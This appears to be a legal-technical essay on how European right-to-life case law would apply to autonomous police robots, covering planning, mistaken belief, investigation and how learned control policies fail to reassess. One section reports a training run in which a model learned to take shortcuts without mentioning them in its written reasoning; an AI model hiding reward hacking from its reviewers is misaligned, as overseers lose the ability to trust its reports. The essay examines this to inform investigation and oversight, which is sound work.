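In September 1995 a driver named Makaratzis went through a red light near the American embassy in Athens and did not stop for the police. According to E-Law Resources' *Makaratzis v Greece*, he broke through five roadblocks before stopping at a petrol station. Police bullets hit Makaratzis, who was unarmed, in the foot, arm, buttock and chest, but he survived.

In the European Court of Human Rights case *Makaratzis v. Greece* (2004), police officers described a chaotic pursuit. The control centre had warned them that the driver, Makaratzis, was armed and dangerous. Investigators later collected 33 police guns, but none of them had fired a bullet that doctors removed from Makaratzis, because other officers had joined the pursuit and then left. One officer at a petrol station heard shots without knowing whether the driver or the police had fired them, and then fired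 too, to intimidate the driver.

The Greek law on police firearms dated from 1943, during the German occupation. It allowed officers to shoot in many situations, such as when dispersing a public gathering, without being liable for the consequences. A 1991 decree required them to exhaust milder methods first. The European Court of Human Rights (2004) still found the legal framework inadequate and held that Greece had violated the right to life, even though Makaratzis survived the shooting.

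The Bulgarian rules in effect in *Nachova and Others v. Bulgaria* (2005) were clearer but worse. They allowed lethal force to arrest a soldier for even the most minor offence, which the Court noted "as a matter of grave concern", according to the online Human Rights Guide. In that case, a military police officer shot dead two unarmed conscripts who had escaped from custody while serving sentences for absence without leave.

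### Gas, grenades and rubber bullets

In October 2002 Chechen gunmen with explosives took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre. After almost three days, Russian forces ended the siege by pumping a narcotic gas into the building and storming it. More than 120 hostages died. In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the Court accepted the decision to use the gas, because an explosion was a real danger and the gas gave most hostages a good chance of survival. It found a violation in the rescue, because evacuation began late, medical workers did not know which gas had been used, and there was too little treatment at the scene. The Court judged the rescue more strictly than the decision to storm the theatre because the authorities had more time to prepare the rescue and more control over it.

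One night in October 2014, French gendarmes were clashing with masked protesters at the site of a planned dam at Sivens. A gendarme threw an OF-F1 explosive grenade over a barrier in the dark. It landed between the neck and the rucksack of Rémi Fraisse, a 21-year-old who had taken no part in the violence, and killed him. Dejean de la Bâtie (2025), in *Fraisse et al. v. France*, explains that the French courts held nobody criminally responsible because the law listed the grenade as a standard weapon for crowd control, a superior had ordered its use, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

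In February 2025 the European Court unanimously found that France had violated Fraisse's right to life. It did not rule on anyone's individual responsibility, according to JURIST's *Europe rights court rules France violated right to life*. No other European country's forces used this grenade. France had set no specific safety distance for it, had no binding rule against lobbing it and gave no training in its use. The prefect, the civilian official in charge, was not at the scene. By the time of the judgment, France had banned the grenade and tightened civilian oversight, so, as Dejean de la Bâtie notes, the law the Court condemned no longer existed.

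The Grand Chamber has since ruled on police use of less-lethal weapons. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that on 11 December 2025, in *Tsaava and Others v. Georgia*, the court found a violation of Article 3 of the Convention, which bans inhuman or degrading treatment. The case concerned kinetic impact projectiles, such as rubber bullets, which Georgian police had fired at a demonstration outside parliament in 2019. A state therefore could not avoid review in Strasbourg by arming its autonomous systems only with less-lethal weapons.

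### Seven questions for a machine

According to the summary in the Icelandic Human Rights Centre's *Positive Obligations Imposed by the Right to Life*, planners must prepare for contingencies, leave a margin for error, consider enough alternatives and have a procedure for reviewing the use of force. The cases support a longer list of questions. The Court developed them for operations carried out by people, so the last column of the table is an analogy.

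| Subject | What the Court asks | Matching decision for a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Did planners pass on their doubts as well as their conclusions? | What data to train it on, and what to tell it on the way to an incident |
| Alternatives | Could the authorities have acted earlier or more gently? | Whether to deploy it, and what it can do besides use force |
| Rules | Did strict, clear rules limit the weapon? | The threshold at which force begins, and who sets it |
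| Training | Did training teach restraint as well as speed? | What the reward encourages and penalises |
| Equipment | Was the weapon suitable, with rules for its particular dangers? | Which weapon and sensors it has, and how close to people it may use them |
| Command | Did someone with authority stay in control? | Who can stop it, and who approves changes to its software |
| Medical help | Was treatment ready for the injuries that planners could foresee? | Who goes with it, and what they know about its weapon |

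Training data is a kind of intelligence, because a policy learns from it how common danger is. In an invented example, developers train a policy on video clips in which half the people are armed, while on the street only one in 50 is. In both settings, 80% of armed people stand in a certain way, and so do 10% of everyone else. Someone who stands that way is therefore armed 89% of the time in the clips but only 14% of the time on the street. A machine that used the 89% figure on the street would greatly overestimate the chance that such a person was armed, even before anyone briefed it.

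A briefing can introduce the same error. Suppose a dispatcher hears that a man has a "possible gun" and the software records a probability of 1 that he is armed. Under the ordinary rules for updating probabilities, a probability of 1 can never fall, so a machine that applied those rules would not lower its estimate even if it detected that his hands were empty.

The question about alternatives applies to a system's training reward as well as to the decision to deploy it. In Gibraltar the authorities delayed the arrests partly to gather evidence for a trial. If developers reward a system for subduing an armed man but not for locking a gate before he arrives, training will favour letting the confrontation happen. If the police had time to send a negotiator to a siege, a court would ask why they sent a robot with a shock device instead.

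*McCann* shows the risk of relying on a well-written manual. A manufacturer's manual might limit force to cases of absolute necessity while the software uses force whenever a threat score passes 0.6. In practice, that threshold would determine when force is used, and if it were set low enough, it would have the same fault as the Bulgarian regulations.

A machine could do better than the gendarme at Sivens. Engineers could program it never to release a weapon within a fixed distance of a person or into a space its sensors cannot cover, and it would still follow those rules at two in the morning. But someone would first have to determine the safe distance, which France had not done for the grenade used at Sivens.

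The Finnish siege is a good model of command, because a senior officer approved the change in instructions before anyone fired at J.'s leg. A software update that alters when a machine uses force is also a change of orders, even if an engineer makes it when no incident is under way, and it should need similar approval. Commanders would also have to consider how machines affect each other. Several robots at one incident could repeat the Athens shooting if each treated the sound of another's weapon as evidence that the suspect was armed.

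When nobody travels with the machine, medical help is the easiest item on the list to overlook. A drone might reach a school corridor in 15 seconds and disable someone many minutes before an ambulance arrives. After *Finogenov*, its operators would need to have paramedics on the way and tell them what the drone had used on the person.

A state also needs evidence that it planned an operation with care. The legal scholar Juliet Chevalier-Watts describes *Ergi v. Turkey* (1998), in which a bullet killed a woman during a military ambush and nobody proved who had fired it. The Court still held Turkey responsible, inferring from the lack of evidence about the planning that the authorities had taken too few precautions. In *McCann*, official secrecy had limited the inquest's questions about SAS training, but the Court still counted the training against the United Kingdom. A police force would be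 in a weak position if the supplier of its autonomous system kept the training data as a trade secret.

### How far the soldiers resemble a learned policy

Of the people in these cases, the SAS soldiers most resemble a machine. Their training had largely determined how they would respond to a threatening movement, and the officials who briefed them knew this. The Court concluded that an automatic response demands greater care over the information that triggers it. That conclusion applies directly to a learned policy, where the person who enters "armed" in the incident record may in effect be deciding that the machine will shoot.

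But a soldier can depart from training. The firearms guide for the Gibraltar police told officers that the final decision to shoot was their own, and that a briefing about a dangerous suspect did not by itself justify shooting. French lawyers use the term "intelligent bayonets" to argue that subordinates should not obey blindly. A soldier might see that Farrell looked frightened and hold fire. A learned policy has no separate judgement with which to overrule its training. It may behave unexpectedly in a scene unlike its training data, but such an accident is as likely to cause a shooting as to prevent one. Its planners therefore cannot count on anyone at the scene to correct their mistakes. However, soldiers also depart from their training out of panic or anger.

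Four soldiers fired in Gibraltar, whereas the same policy may run on thousands of machines. Suppose 1% of officers would mistake an asthmatic man reaching for his inhaler for someone drawing a gun. If a different officer handled each of 1,000 such encounters in a year, there would be about ten mistakes. Now suppose machines handle all 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that their shared policy misreads the scene every time. The expected number of mistakes is still ten, but the most likely number is zero, and there is a 1% chance of 1,000 unless someone intervenes.

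The dissenters in *McCann* had a point when they said that a court should not use hindsight to blame planners for what they could not have known. The first time a machine shoots a man holding an inhaler, its developers may be able to say the same. After that, the police know that every other machine with the same software may do it too. If they leave the machines on the street, the next shooting is foreseeable, and they can no longer use the argument that succeeded in *Giuliani*, that nobody could have predicted the attack. The police can also switch off or update every machine in a day, while retraining a thousand officers might take years.

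The Court is reluctant to second-guess an officer who has to react in the heat of the moment, but a developer who chooses a threshold months in advance has much more time. However, the developer knows less about the particular case. The commissioner in Gibraltar had the suspects' names and photographs, whereas a developer knows nothing about the person the machine will encounter.

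## Mistaken belief, responsibility and investigation

The soldiers in Gibraltar killed three people to stop them from setting off a bomb that was not there. The European Court faulted the planning of the operation but excused the soldiers because they honestly believed there was a bomb. If an autonomous system shot someone by mistake, it would be unclear whose belief a court should examine, and investigators could not interview the system about what it had detected.

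### Honest belief and the reasonable officer

Under the test in *McCann*, force based on a mistaken belief can be lawful if the officer held the belief honestly and it was "perceived, for good reasons, to be valid at the time". The European Court of Human Rights thought that a stricter rule would put an "unrealistic burden" on police and might lead to deaths, including those of officers.

*McCann* left open whether the officer's reasons had to be good by the officer's own judgment or by an objective standard. The Court settled this in *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016). On 22 July 2005, police in London mistook a Brazilian man, Jean Charles de Menezes, for a suicide bomber and shot him dead on an underground train. Prosecutors charged no individual officer. De Menezes's cousin complained that English law had prevented the authorities from considering whether the officers' belief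 was reasonable as well as honest.

In English law, an honestly held mistaken belief can support a claim of self-defence even if it was unreasonable. The reasonableness of the belief matters mainly as evidence of whether the person really held it. The European Court found no significant difference between this rule and its own. It judges an officer's reasons from the officer's position and asks mainly whether the belief was honest and genuine. If the officer had no good reasons for the belief, even from that position, the Court will find it hard to accept that the belief was honest. The Court also noted that it had never found a violation where someone acting in self-defence had an honest belief but poor grounds for it. Even when the belief is honest, the amount of force must be reasonable for the danger the officer believed existed.

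Critics think this is too generous. *The Police Are Innocent as Long as...* (2018), in the Columbia Human Rights Law Review, cites the case of Bennett, whom police shot dead because they thought his cigarette lighter was a gun. The criticism has force, since a frightened or prejudiced officer can be sincere. The rules on planning partly compensate for this, because the state may still be responsible for whatever led the officer to the mistake.

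American courts, by contrast, judge all force used in an arrest or stop by "objective reasonableness", a test the U.S. Supreme Court set in *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, who was diabetic, had hurried out of a shop because the queue for orange juice was too long. An officer named Connor became suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in, and police injured him. The Court rejected the argument that Graham had to prove malice. FLETC, which trains U.S. federal officers, explains that Connor may have honestly taken Graham for a shoplifter, but that his personal beliefs are irrelevant. Courts ask whether a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, could have believed that the force was reasonable.

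The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a man holds up his phone to film an arrest at midday, five metres from an officer who was shot at the week before. The officer sincerely believes the phone is a gun and fires. The European Court might excuse the shot if it believed him, though the more obvious the phone was, the more the court would doubt him. An American court would probably find the shot unlawful, because a reasonable officer would have seen a phone. Now suppose it is dusk, the man is pointing the phone with both hands, and the officer fires because the man insulted him, without caring what the man is holding. The American test may protect this officer, since a reasonable officer could have seen a gun, but the European test does not, because he did not honestly believe there was any danger.

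Like the second officer, a machine may fire without holding any belief. An American court could compare the machine's conduct with a reasonable officer's without deciding whether machines have beliefs. The European Court would have to decide whose belief to examine before it could apply its honest belief test.

### Whose belief counts when a machine errs

Suppose an armed autonomous robot is guarding a railway station. A traveller raises a black phone above the crowd to photograph the departure board. The robot's software classifies the phone as a pistol, and the robot shoots him. A court looking for the belief behind the shooting could consider the software's estimate, the belief of the officer who switched the robot on, or the beliefs of the people who designed and approved it.

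#### The machine's estimate

Suppose the software had calculated a 94% probability that the object was a gun. That estimate resembles a belief, but the honesty test would be useless for assessing it. The test exists partly to catch officers who lie about what they saw. The software's estimate would pass every time, however bad it was, because the software really did calculate it.

Treating the estimate as an honest belief would also reward manufacturers for making their software overestimate danger. If they raised every score, the law would excuse more of the robot's mistakes. An inflated score could also justify more force, because the amount a court allows depends on how much danger the shooter believed there was.

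The estimate is better used as evidence. It had a sound basis if about 94% of the objects given that score in realistic tests were guns, but not if only 30% were. Even an accurate score can leave out relevant cues. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) warns that video systems sold as weapon detectors may not properly account for tone of voice, facial expression and similar cues. An officer might have noticed, for example, that the traveller was squinting at the departure board.

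#### The operator's belief in the machine

The sergeant who activated the robot that morning sincerely believed that it would shoot only armed attackers. People may rely on what others tell them, as the soldiers in *McCann* relied on their briefing. This rule would help an officer who, under human authorisation, watched the video, saw the label "gun, 94%" and approved the shot. It helps the sergeant much less, because human rights law requires someone to judge the danger that the particular person poses, and she had no belief about the traveller, whom she never saw.

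Her trust in the robot could still protect her from personal blame. Human Rights Watch expects it to be difficult to convict operators when machines they cannot understand act unpredictably. But if she had seen the robot aim at a commuter's umbrella the week before and left it running, a court might doubt that she honestly thought it was safe. Even if she was blameless, that would not make the shot lawful. A court would have to ask who told her that the robot was reliable, and on what evidence.

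#### The people who designed and approved it

Designers and police chiefs would have beliefs about the system's error rate, not about the person it shot. Suppose tests showed that the software mistakes one phone in a million for a gun and fires, and that the robots see five million phones a year. The people who approved the system would expect about five such shootings a year. When one happened, they could not plead an honest mistake, because they had estimated the risk correctly.

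They might have that excuse if the tests had misled them, for instance because the people in the tests only ever held phones to their ears. A court could then examine whether they had good reasons to trust the tests and whether they should have asked for outside advice.

Knowing the error rate cannot be enough to make someone responsible for the errors. A police chief who issues pistols knows that some officer will eventually mistake a phone for a gun and kill someone, but few people would call that death the chief's doing. A court can examine what the officer believed about the person they shot. No human has such a belief when an autonomous system fires, so all of the scrutiny must fall on the decision to approve the system. The approvers would need to show that the lives the system would save justified the expected errors, and that no safer option would have saved those lives.

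This approach, which treats the software's estimate and the operator's trust as evidence, is the most convincing of the three. However, the relevant knowledge may be spread among many people. A test engineer might have known about phones held overhead, while the official who bought the robots read only a summary. In *McCann*, the European Court of Human Rights stressed that it was not assessing anyone's criminal responsibility. It can therefore hold a state responsible without finding one person who knew everything.

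A homicide prosecution would be harder, but prosecutors could charge the police force itself with a health and safety offence. In 2007 a jury convicted London's Metropolitan Police of such an offence over the operation in which de Menezes died. A similar charge would suit a robot shooting because it concerns how an organisation managed a risk rather than what someone believed when the gun fired. A fine paid by taxpayers would probably not satisfy critics who say that autonomous weapons leave nobody accountable.

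### Stress and self-defence

The European Court's allowance for decisions made in the heat of the moment covers officers who may be frightened, short of time and unable to see clearly. A machine feels no fear, so that part of the allowance does not apply to it. It also cannot claim self-defence. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) point out in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* that a robot is property under American law and does not have a person's right to protect itself.

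Lack of time and a poor view can affect a machine too. If the traveller's phone was visible for only a fifth of a second, perhaps no software could have identified it, and some allowance would be fair. But such a short glimpse would often be a reason to wait for a better look, unless bystanders are in danger. If the camera had a clear view for two seconds, the error lies in the software.

The law may excuse people who hit a robot under stress. Zhu and colleagues describe a tired person walking home at night while a robot follows quietly at a constant distance and then speeds up to pass. The walker might reasonably feel threatened and hit it. They argue that the law should make it easier to justify self-defence against a robot than against a person, because most people do not know how robots behave. Human Rights Watch says that a machine could also mistake someone's fear of it for threatening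 behaviour. A police robot that treated every blow as an attack might therefore use force against someone acting in lawful self-defence.

### A reasonable person standard for AI

Since honest belief fits machines badly, courts could judge all of them by a standard closer to the American one. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that researchers should design and test AI systems to behave as a reasonable person would, and should study what types of mistakes a system makes as well as how many. In many areas of law, courts already assess outward conduct rather than hidden intentions. Rane gives the example of a Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for false information from its chatbot without having to determine what the chatbot "meant".

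A court could assess the station robot's mistake without a theory of machine belief. It could show the robot's footage to trained officers and ask whether any of them would have seen a gun. If none would have, that would be strong evidence against the people who deployed the robot.

Machines make different mistakes from people, which makes it difficult to judge both by whether a mistake was reasonable. In a hypothetical example, officers and robots each encounter 100,000 people holding phones in similar conditions. The officers mistake ten phones for guns and shoot, always in poor light. The robots do so twice, both times in full daylight because of an unusual phone case. A standard that excuses only reasonable mistakes might excuse all ten of the officers' shootings but would excuse neither of the robots', even though the robots made fewer mistakes.

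A police chief comparing robots with officers should care that the robots make fewer mistakes. But a low error rate does not show that shooting this traveller was justified, and his family is entitled to an answer about his case. Courts should also be able to expect more of a robot than of a reasonable officer. A robot may be able to zoom in or detect heat, and a court that judged it by an officer's eyesight would excuse mistakes the robot could have avoided. Rane notes that the reasonable person is not the average person, who may occasionally text while driving. Similarly, courts could expect a machine to make full use of its sensors even if officers typically see less.

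### What an investigation must establish

When the state's agents kill someone, the right to life also requires an effective official investigation. A state can breach this duty even if the killing was lawful, and an investigation can satisfy it without leading to a conviction.

In *Armani Da Silva*, the European Court set out what makes an investigation effective. The investigators must be independent of the people involved, in practice as well as on paper. They must work promptly, follow obvious lines of inquiry and take reasonable steps to secure the evidence. The victim's family must have enough access to protect its interests, and there must be some public scrutiny. Above all, the investigation must be able to establish the facts, determine whether the force was justified, and lead to those responsible being identified and, if appropriate, punished.

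The independent commission that investigated de Menezes's death kept more than 800 exhibits and took nearly 890 witness statements. It was not told of the shooting immediately, and it raised concerns about CCTV tapes from the station, missing hard drives from the train and a surveillance log that someone might have altered. The European Court of Human Rights thought that none of these problems proved central, and decided by 13 votes to four that the United Kingdom had met its duty to investigate. Judge López Guerra (2016), dissenting, did not think the investigation was adequate.

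An inquiry with hundreds of witnesses can still proceed if a hard drive is missing. After a shooting by a robot, bystanders could describe what the traveller did, but only the robot's records could show how its software interpreted those actions. Investigators would need at least these records, covering both the shot and the minutes before it.

| Record | What it would help establish in the station case |
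|---|---|
| Original sensor data | Whether the phone was recognisable, and whether anyone was in danger |
| Estimates of threat | When the software classified the phone as a gun, and how confident it was |
| Options considered | Whether it evaluated waiting, a warning or calling an officer |
| Software version and settings | Exactly which system fired, and who had approved it |
| Human commands | Who activated it, what they told it, and whether anyone tried to stop it |
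| Timing, on a single clock | How long it had to look, and whether a command to stop arrived before the shot |

Some of these records might not exist. A learned policy can turn camera images directly into actions without producing a separate threat estimate or comparing a list of options. Developers could train it to report a threat score, but investigators would have to check whether the score had anything to do with the decision to fire.

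A routine update might overwrite the software version the night after the shooting. If it were kept, investigators could run it on the same footage, replace the phone with a wallet or an empty hand, and see whether it would still fire, which is impossible to do with an officer. If the software includes random choices, they would need to run it many times. This line of inquiry is so obvious that failing to preserve the software and footage it requires could make the whole investigation inadequate.

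Investigators also need to be able to run these tests themselves. If only the manufacturer can read the logs, investigators depend on a company with a strong interest in the result, which is hard to reconcile with practical independence. The Court does not require the authorities to publish everything they collect, so they could protect some trade secrets, but they could not do so by withholding evidence from investigators.

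### Why a machine's written reasons may mislead

Some robots use models that write out their reasoning before they act. An investigator might find a log entry from just before the shot, such as "man aiming pistol at crowd, no time for warning". The entry might not describe what caused the robot to fire, even though it reads like an officer's statement.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves a robot's performance from reasoning that reflects how it chose its action. They compared a self-driving model before and after further training by trial and reward, using 200 scenes. The training often brought the planned route closer to an expert driver's even when the written reasoning did not improve or got worse. Even an explanation that is perfectly consistent with the action does not prove how the model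 chose it, because the model may have chosen it in another way and produced a matching justification.

Foutter and colleagues check an explanation by changing the scene. If a car's stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree, the car should stay in its lane when they edit the tree out of the picture. In the station case, investigators could remove the crowd from the footage. If the robot still fired, its written explanation that it was protecting the crowd would be false or at least incomplete.

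A robot's written reasoning can affect its actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave a simulated robot a corrupted instruction but replaced its reasoning with the text it had produced for the correct instruction. This restored 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the corrupted instruction, so the text clearly influenced the robot's movements. But corrupting the reasoning did the most damage in tasks where language alone determined the goal. A police robot would judge danger largely from its camera, so its written reasoning might have less effect on what it does.

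Speed may make the problem worse. *Fast ECoT* (2025) tested a method in which a robot's reasoning is updated separately from its actions, so the robot can act without waiting for new text. The reasoning generally had less influence on the actions, probably because it was out of date. A police robot that had to react in a third of a second might have the same problem, and its log might contain reasoning based on the scene before the traveller raised his phone.

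Training can also teach a model to leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

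During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

This was one small experiment and did not involve a robot, but a police supplier could easily make the same mistake. If reviewers marked a robot down in training whenever it wrote "object unclear" before firing, it might learn to stop writing that objects were unclear while still firing at them just as often. Investigators should therefore ask for the robot's written reasons and the records of how the supplier trained it to write them.

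## How learned policies can fail to reassess

If a police robot's camera clearly recorded a man dropping his knife but the robot kept shocking him for several seconds, the fault would lie somewhere between the image and the action. Researchers working on robot arms and self-driving cars have reproduced several faults of this kind. Their experiments show how a machine can have the evidence that it should stop and still carry on, but none involved police force, so they don't provide a failure rate for police robots.

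### From image to action

A learned policy is usually a neural network, a calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The robot converts a camera image, the positions of its joints and any written instruction into lists of numbers. The network turns these into a new list, such as the angle each joint should reach a fiftieth of a second later. The motors move, the camera takes another image, and the loop repeats. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network trained first on pictures and text and then to output movements.

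Nothing in this loop requires the robot to determine whether the man is still dangerous. The robot reassesses only if the change in the image alters the network's output, and whether it does depends on the network's training.

Most of the robots described below learned by imitation. A person operates the robot while a computer records each observation *o* and the action *a* that the person chose. Training then adjusts the network to make this total as small as possible:

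total error = Σ distance(π(*o*), *a*)

Here π(*o*) is the action the policy outputs for that observation. The sum weights every recorded moment equally and does not depend on how the encounter ended. The training data also include few of the situations that the policy's own mistakes create. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that small errors lead the robot into situations the demonstrators never reached, where it makes further errors.

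The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. It can find responses that nobody demonstrated. But it typically needs millions of trials or an accurate simulator, according to *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019). Developers could not let a robot practise on real people armed with knives. The score also determines what the policy learns to respond to. If developers reward a robot for subduing a man and do not penalise extra seconds of current, training will not teach it to switch the current off early.

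Learned policies also have little memory. Zeng and colleagues report that widely used imitation policies often receive only the latest one or two images, and according to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation. Two images may show that a man's hand is moving, but they leave out the earlier events that courts must consider under *Barnes*.

### Committing to a block of actions

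Many policies output a block of future actions, called an action chunk. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, used a model whose blocks contain 50 actions of 20 milliseconds each. A robot that carries out the whole block is committed to those actions for one second. Its camera may keep recording, but nothing it records can affect the robot's movements until the block ends.

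Most robots carry out only part of each block. The standard method in that experiment executed 25 actions, or half a second's worth, then paused while the model computed the next block. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a related model, π0, executes 16 or 25 of its 50 actions, depending on the robot.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated the resulting reaction delay in *FASTER*. Let *L* be the time the robot needs to compute a block of actions and *E* the time it spends executing actions before it starts computing again. The delay varies because the knife may fall at any point in the cycle. If the robot pauses to compute, the delay is between *L* and 2*L* + *E*, averaging 1.5*L* + 0.5*E*. If it computes the next block while moving, the delay is between *L* and *L* + *E*, averaging *L* + 0.5*E*.

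The table applies these formulas to a robot that performs 50 actions a second and needs 0.1 seconds to compute a block.

| Method | Average delay (seconds) | Longest delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Execute 50 actions, then pause to compute | 0.65 | 1.20 |
| Execute 25 actions, then pause to compute | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Execute 25 actions, computing while moving | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Execute 5 actions, computing while moving | 0.15 | 0.20 |

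In the earlier example of the dropped knife, the assumed delay was 0.30 seconds. With full blocks, the delay could be four times as long on the same hardware.

#### Revising a block while it runs

A robot that uses short blocks of actions replans often, so it may start to pass an obstacle on the left, then switch to the right and jerk or hit the obstacle. Black and colleagues reduced this problem with a method called real-time chunking, in which the model computes a new block while the robot moves. The model fixes the few actions that the robot will complete before the new block is ready, then fills in the rest so that they follow smoothly and take account of the latest image.

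"Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies" reports tests of its method on six two-armed tasks, including folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay did not slow the robot using this method, but the robot that paused between blocks of actions became steadily slower. This is good evidence that a robot can revise its plan smoothly, but weaker evidence about stopping for a person, which none of the tasks required.

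Lu and colleagues tried to shorten reaction time. Their models start with random numbers and refine them into a block of actions, usually over ten steps. Normally the robot cannot move until all ten steps are finished. Their method completes the first action in one step and sends it to the motors while the model refines the others. For a model called π0.5, the average delay fell from 170 milliseconds with pauses to 112 on a fast graphics card, and from 622 to 372 on a slower one. These figures assume the shortest blocks that each system could manage, so a robot using longer blocks would react more slowly. A police force could also lengthen the delay by buying cheaper, slower hardware.

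*React When You Need To* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a police encounter. A robot arm carried a cube to a plate while a person repeatedly moved a hand into its path. When the robot finished each block of actions before computing another, it failed to avoid the hand in all 20 trials. A version that replanned constantly avoided the hand in 19 of 20 trials but never picked up the cube, because frequent switching between blocks spoiled its grasp. The researchers then added a small network that compared the current image with the one the current plan was based on and triggered a new plan when the scene had changed enough. With this network, the robot picked up the cube and avoided the hand in all 20 trials.

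The small network learned which changes mattered from demonstrations of people adjusting their movements after a disturbance. When a man drops a knife, very little of the image changes compared with when a hand crosses the robot's path. A police version would need many examples of officers changing what they do in response to such small details.

Other methods keep the block of planned actions but adjust them during execution. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes one that uses a small additional network to correct the planned action at every step.

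#### Why designers use long blocks

Designers choose to make a robot commit to a block of actions, and Zeng and colleagues offer a good explanation of why. Human demonstrators act on information that a robot cannot get from two images, such as how long they have already paused. If the robot replans often, it may line up a table leg repeatedly without ever picking it up, whereas a long block carries it past the pause.

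The researchers tested this by giving a furniture-assembly robot more memory. It did best executing six actions at a time when it remembered two images, but only one or two actions at a time when it remembered 16 or 20. After training on 1,000 demonstrations, the best policies that had long memories and executed few actions at a time succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best policy with a short memory. A robot may therefore be able to react quickly without losing much skill, at least on tasks like these.

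Even so, some developers are moving towards longer blocks of actions. *When to Switch* (2026) extends them to reduce pauses, while acknowledging that later actions become unreliable without new observations and trying to correct for this. Longer blocks make sense for a robot that packs boxes, but a police force that bought the same software would get the same reaction delay. The only unavoidable part of that delay is the time needed to compute a response, which faster hardware can shorten.

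### Repeating the last action

Suppose an officer holds a struggling man's arm for seven seconds, lets go when the man calms down, and stands back for three seconds. At 50 actions a second, a recording of this contains 500 actions, only one of which marks a change. A policy that always repeated the previous action would get that one wrong and still score about 99.8%, but on the street it would never let go of the man's arm, even after he calmed down.

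Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe the copycat problem, in which a learned policy repeats the demonstrator's previous action. They argue that this happens when the demonstrator's actions rarely change and recent observations reveal the previous action. In their example of a car at a red light, a policy that copies the driver's last action is wrong only at the moment the light turns green.

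To check whether learned policies copy their previous actions, researchers trained policies on six simulated movement tasks and measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the previous nine alone. The policies were more predictable than the experts they imitated. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was about 38 times smaller for the policy than for the expert. The more predictable policies also tended to perform worse. One simulated walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some simulated animals never started moving.

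Codevilla and colleagues had found the same fault in driving and named it the inertia problem. A stopped car usually stays stopped for the next moment, so their policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and sometimes failed to set off again. More data did not reliably help, because most of it showed the same few simple behaviours. A police robot with this fault might keep waiting while a man attacked someone, or keep using force after he surrendered.

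Leaving the previous action out of a policy's inputs often fails to fix this problem, because the policy can recover the action by comparing successive images, as *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) explains. The problem is also easy to miss. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes a car that brakes late for a pedestrian, or not at all, even though its errors on recorded driving are low.

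#### Where the problem stands now

Copying remains a problem, but not in every kind of policy. *Workspace Models* (2026) lists it among the obstacles to giving robots memory. But *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that a newer type of policy often has the opposite fault of using its past actions too little. Training those policies to predict their past actions as well as future ones tripled their performance. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) used a similar technique and did not always get good results.

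The most worrying recent evidence comes from driving. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (*Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, 2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a route. In simulations based on real recordings, they made the car ahead stop. The model had to brake to avoid hitting the stopped car in 24 of these scenes, and it failed to avoid it in 13 of them.

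The model detected obstacles. In matched scenes with and without an obstacle, a simple program could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal representation whether one was there. But the planned speed mostly followed the car's recent speed, and removing the record of that speed changed the plan roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The model's written reasoning had even less influence. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the distance the model planned to travel changed by only 0.41 metres, so an investigator who read the explanations would have wrongly thought the car was about to stop.

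Without retraining the model, the researchers then added a term to its planning process that steered plans away from the obstacle. In the same 24 scenes, the model no longer hit the stopped car. This is strong evidence that the fault lay in the design, because the model could already brake. But the correction used the obstacle's exact position, which a robot on the street would have to estimate. In a separate set of simulated scenes, a version of the correction that relied on the model's internal signals cut the share of plans that hit the obstacle from 65% to 12%.

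Imitation learning persistently pushes a policy towards repeating its previous action, because the people it learns from mostly continue what they are already doing. Developers can counteract this, but they first need to detect it by testing the policy at moments when the right action changes.

#### Mistaking time for progress

Giving a policy more memory can introduce a related fault, which Zhang and An (2026) describe in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*. They tested a simulated robot that had to put a cube on a target a set number of times and then press a button. Its memory held 32 images spread evenly over the episode, each stamped with the time. The robot succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts, but in only 16 when the researchers made it pause twice for five seconds. It usually failed because it treated the waiting time as progress on the task and pressed the button too soon.

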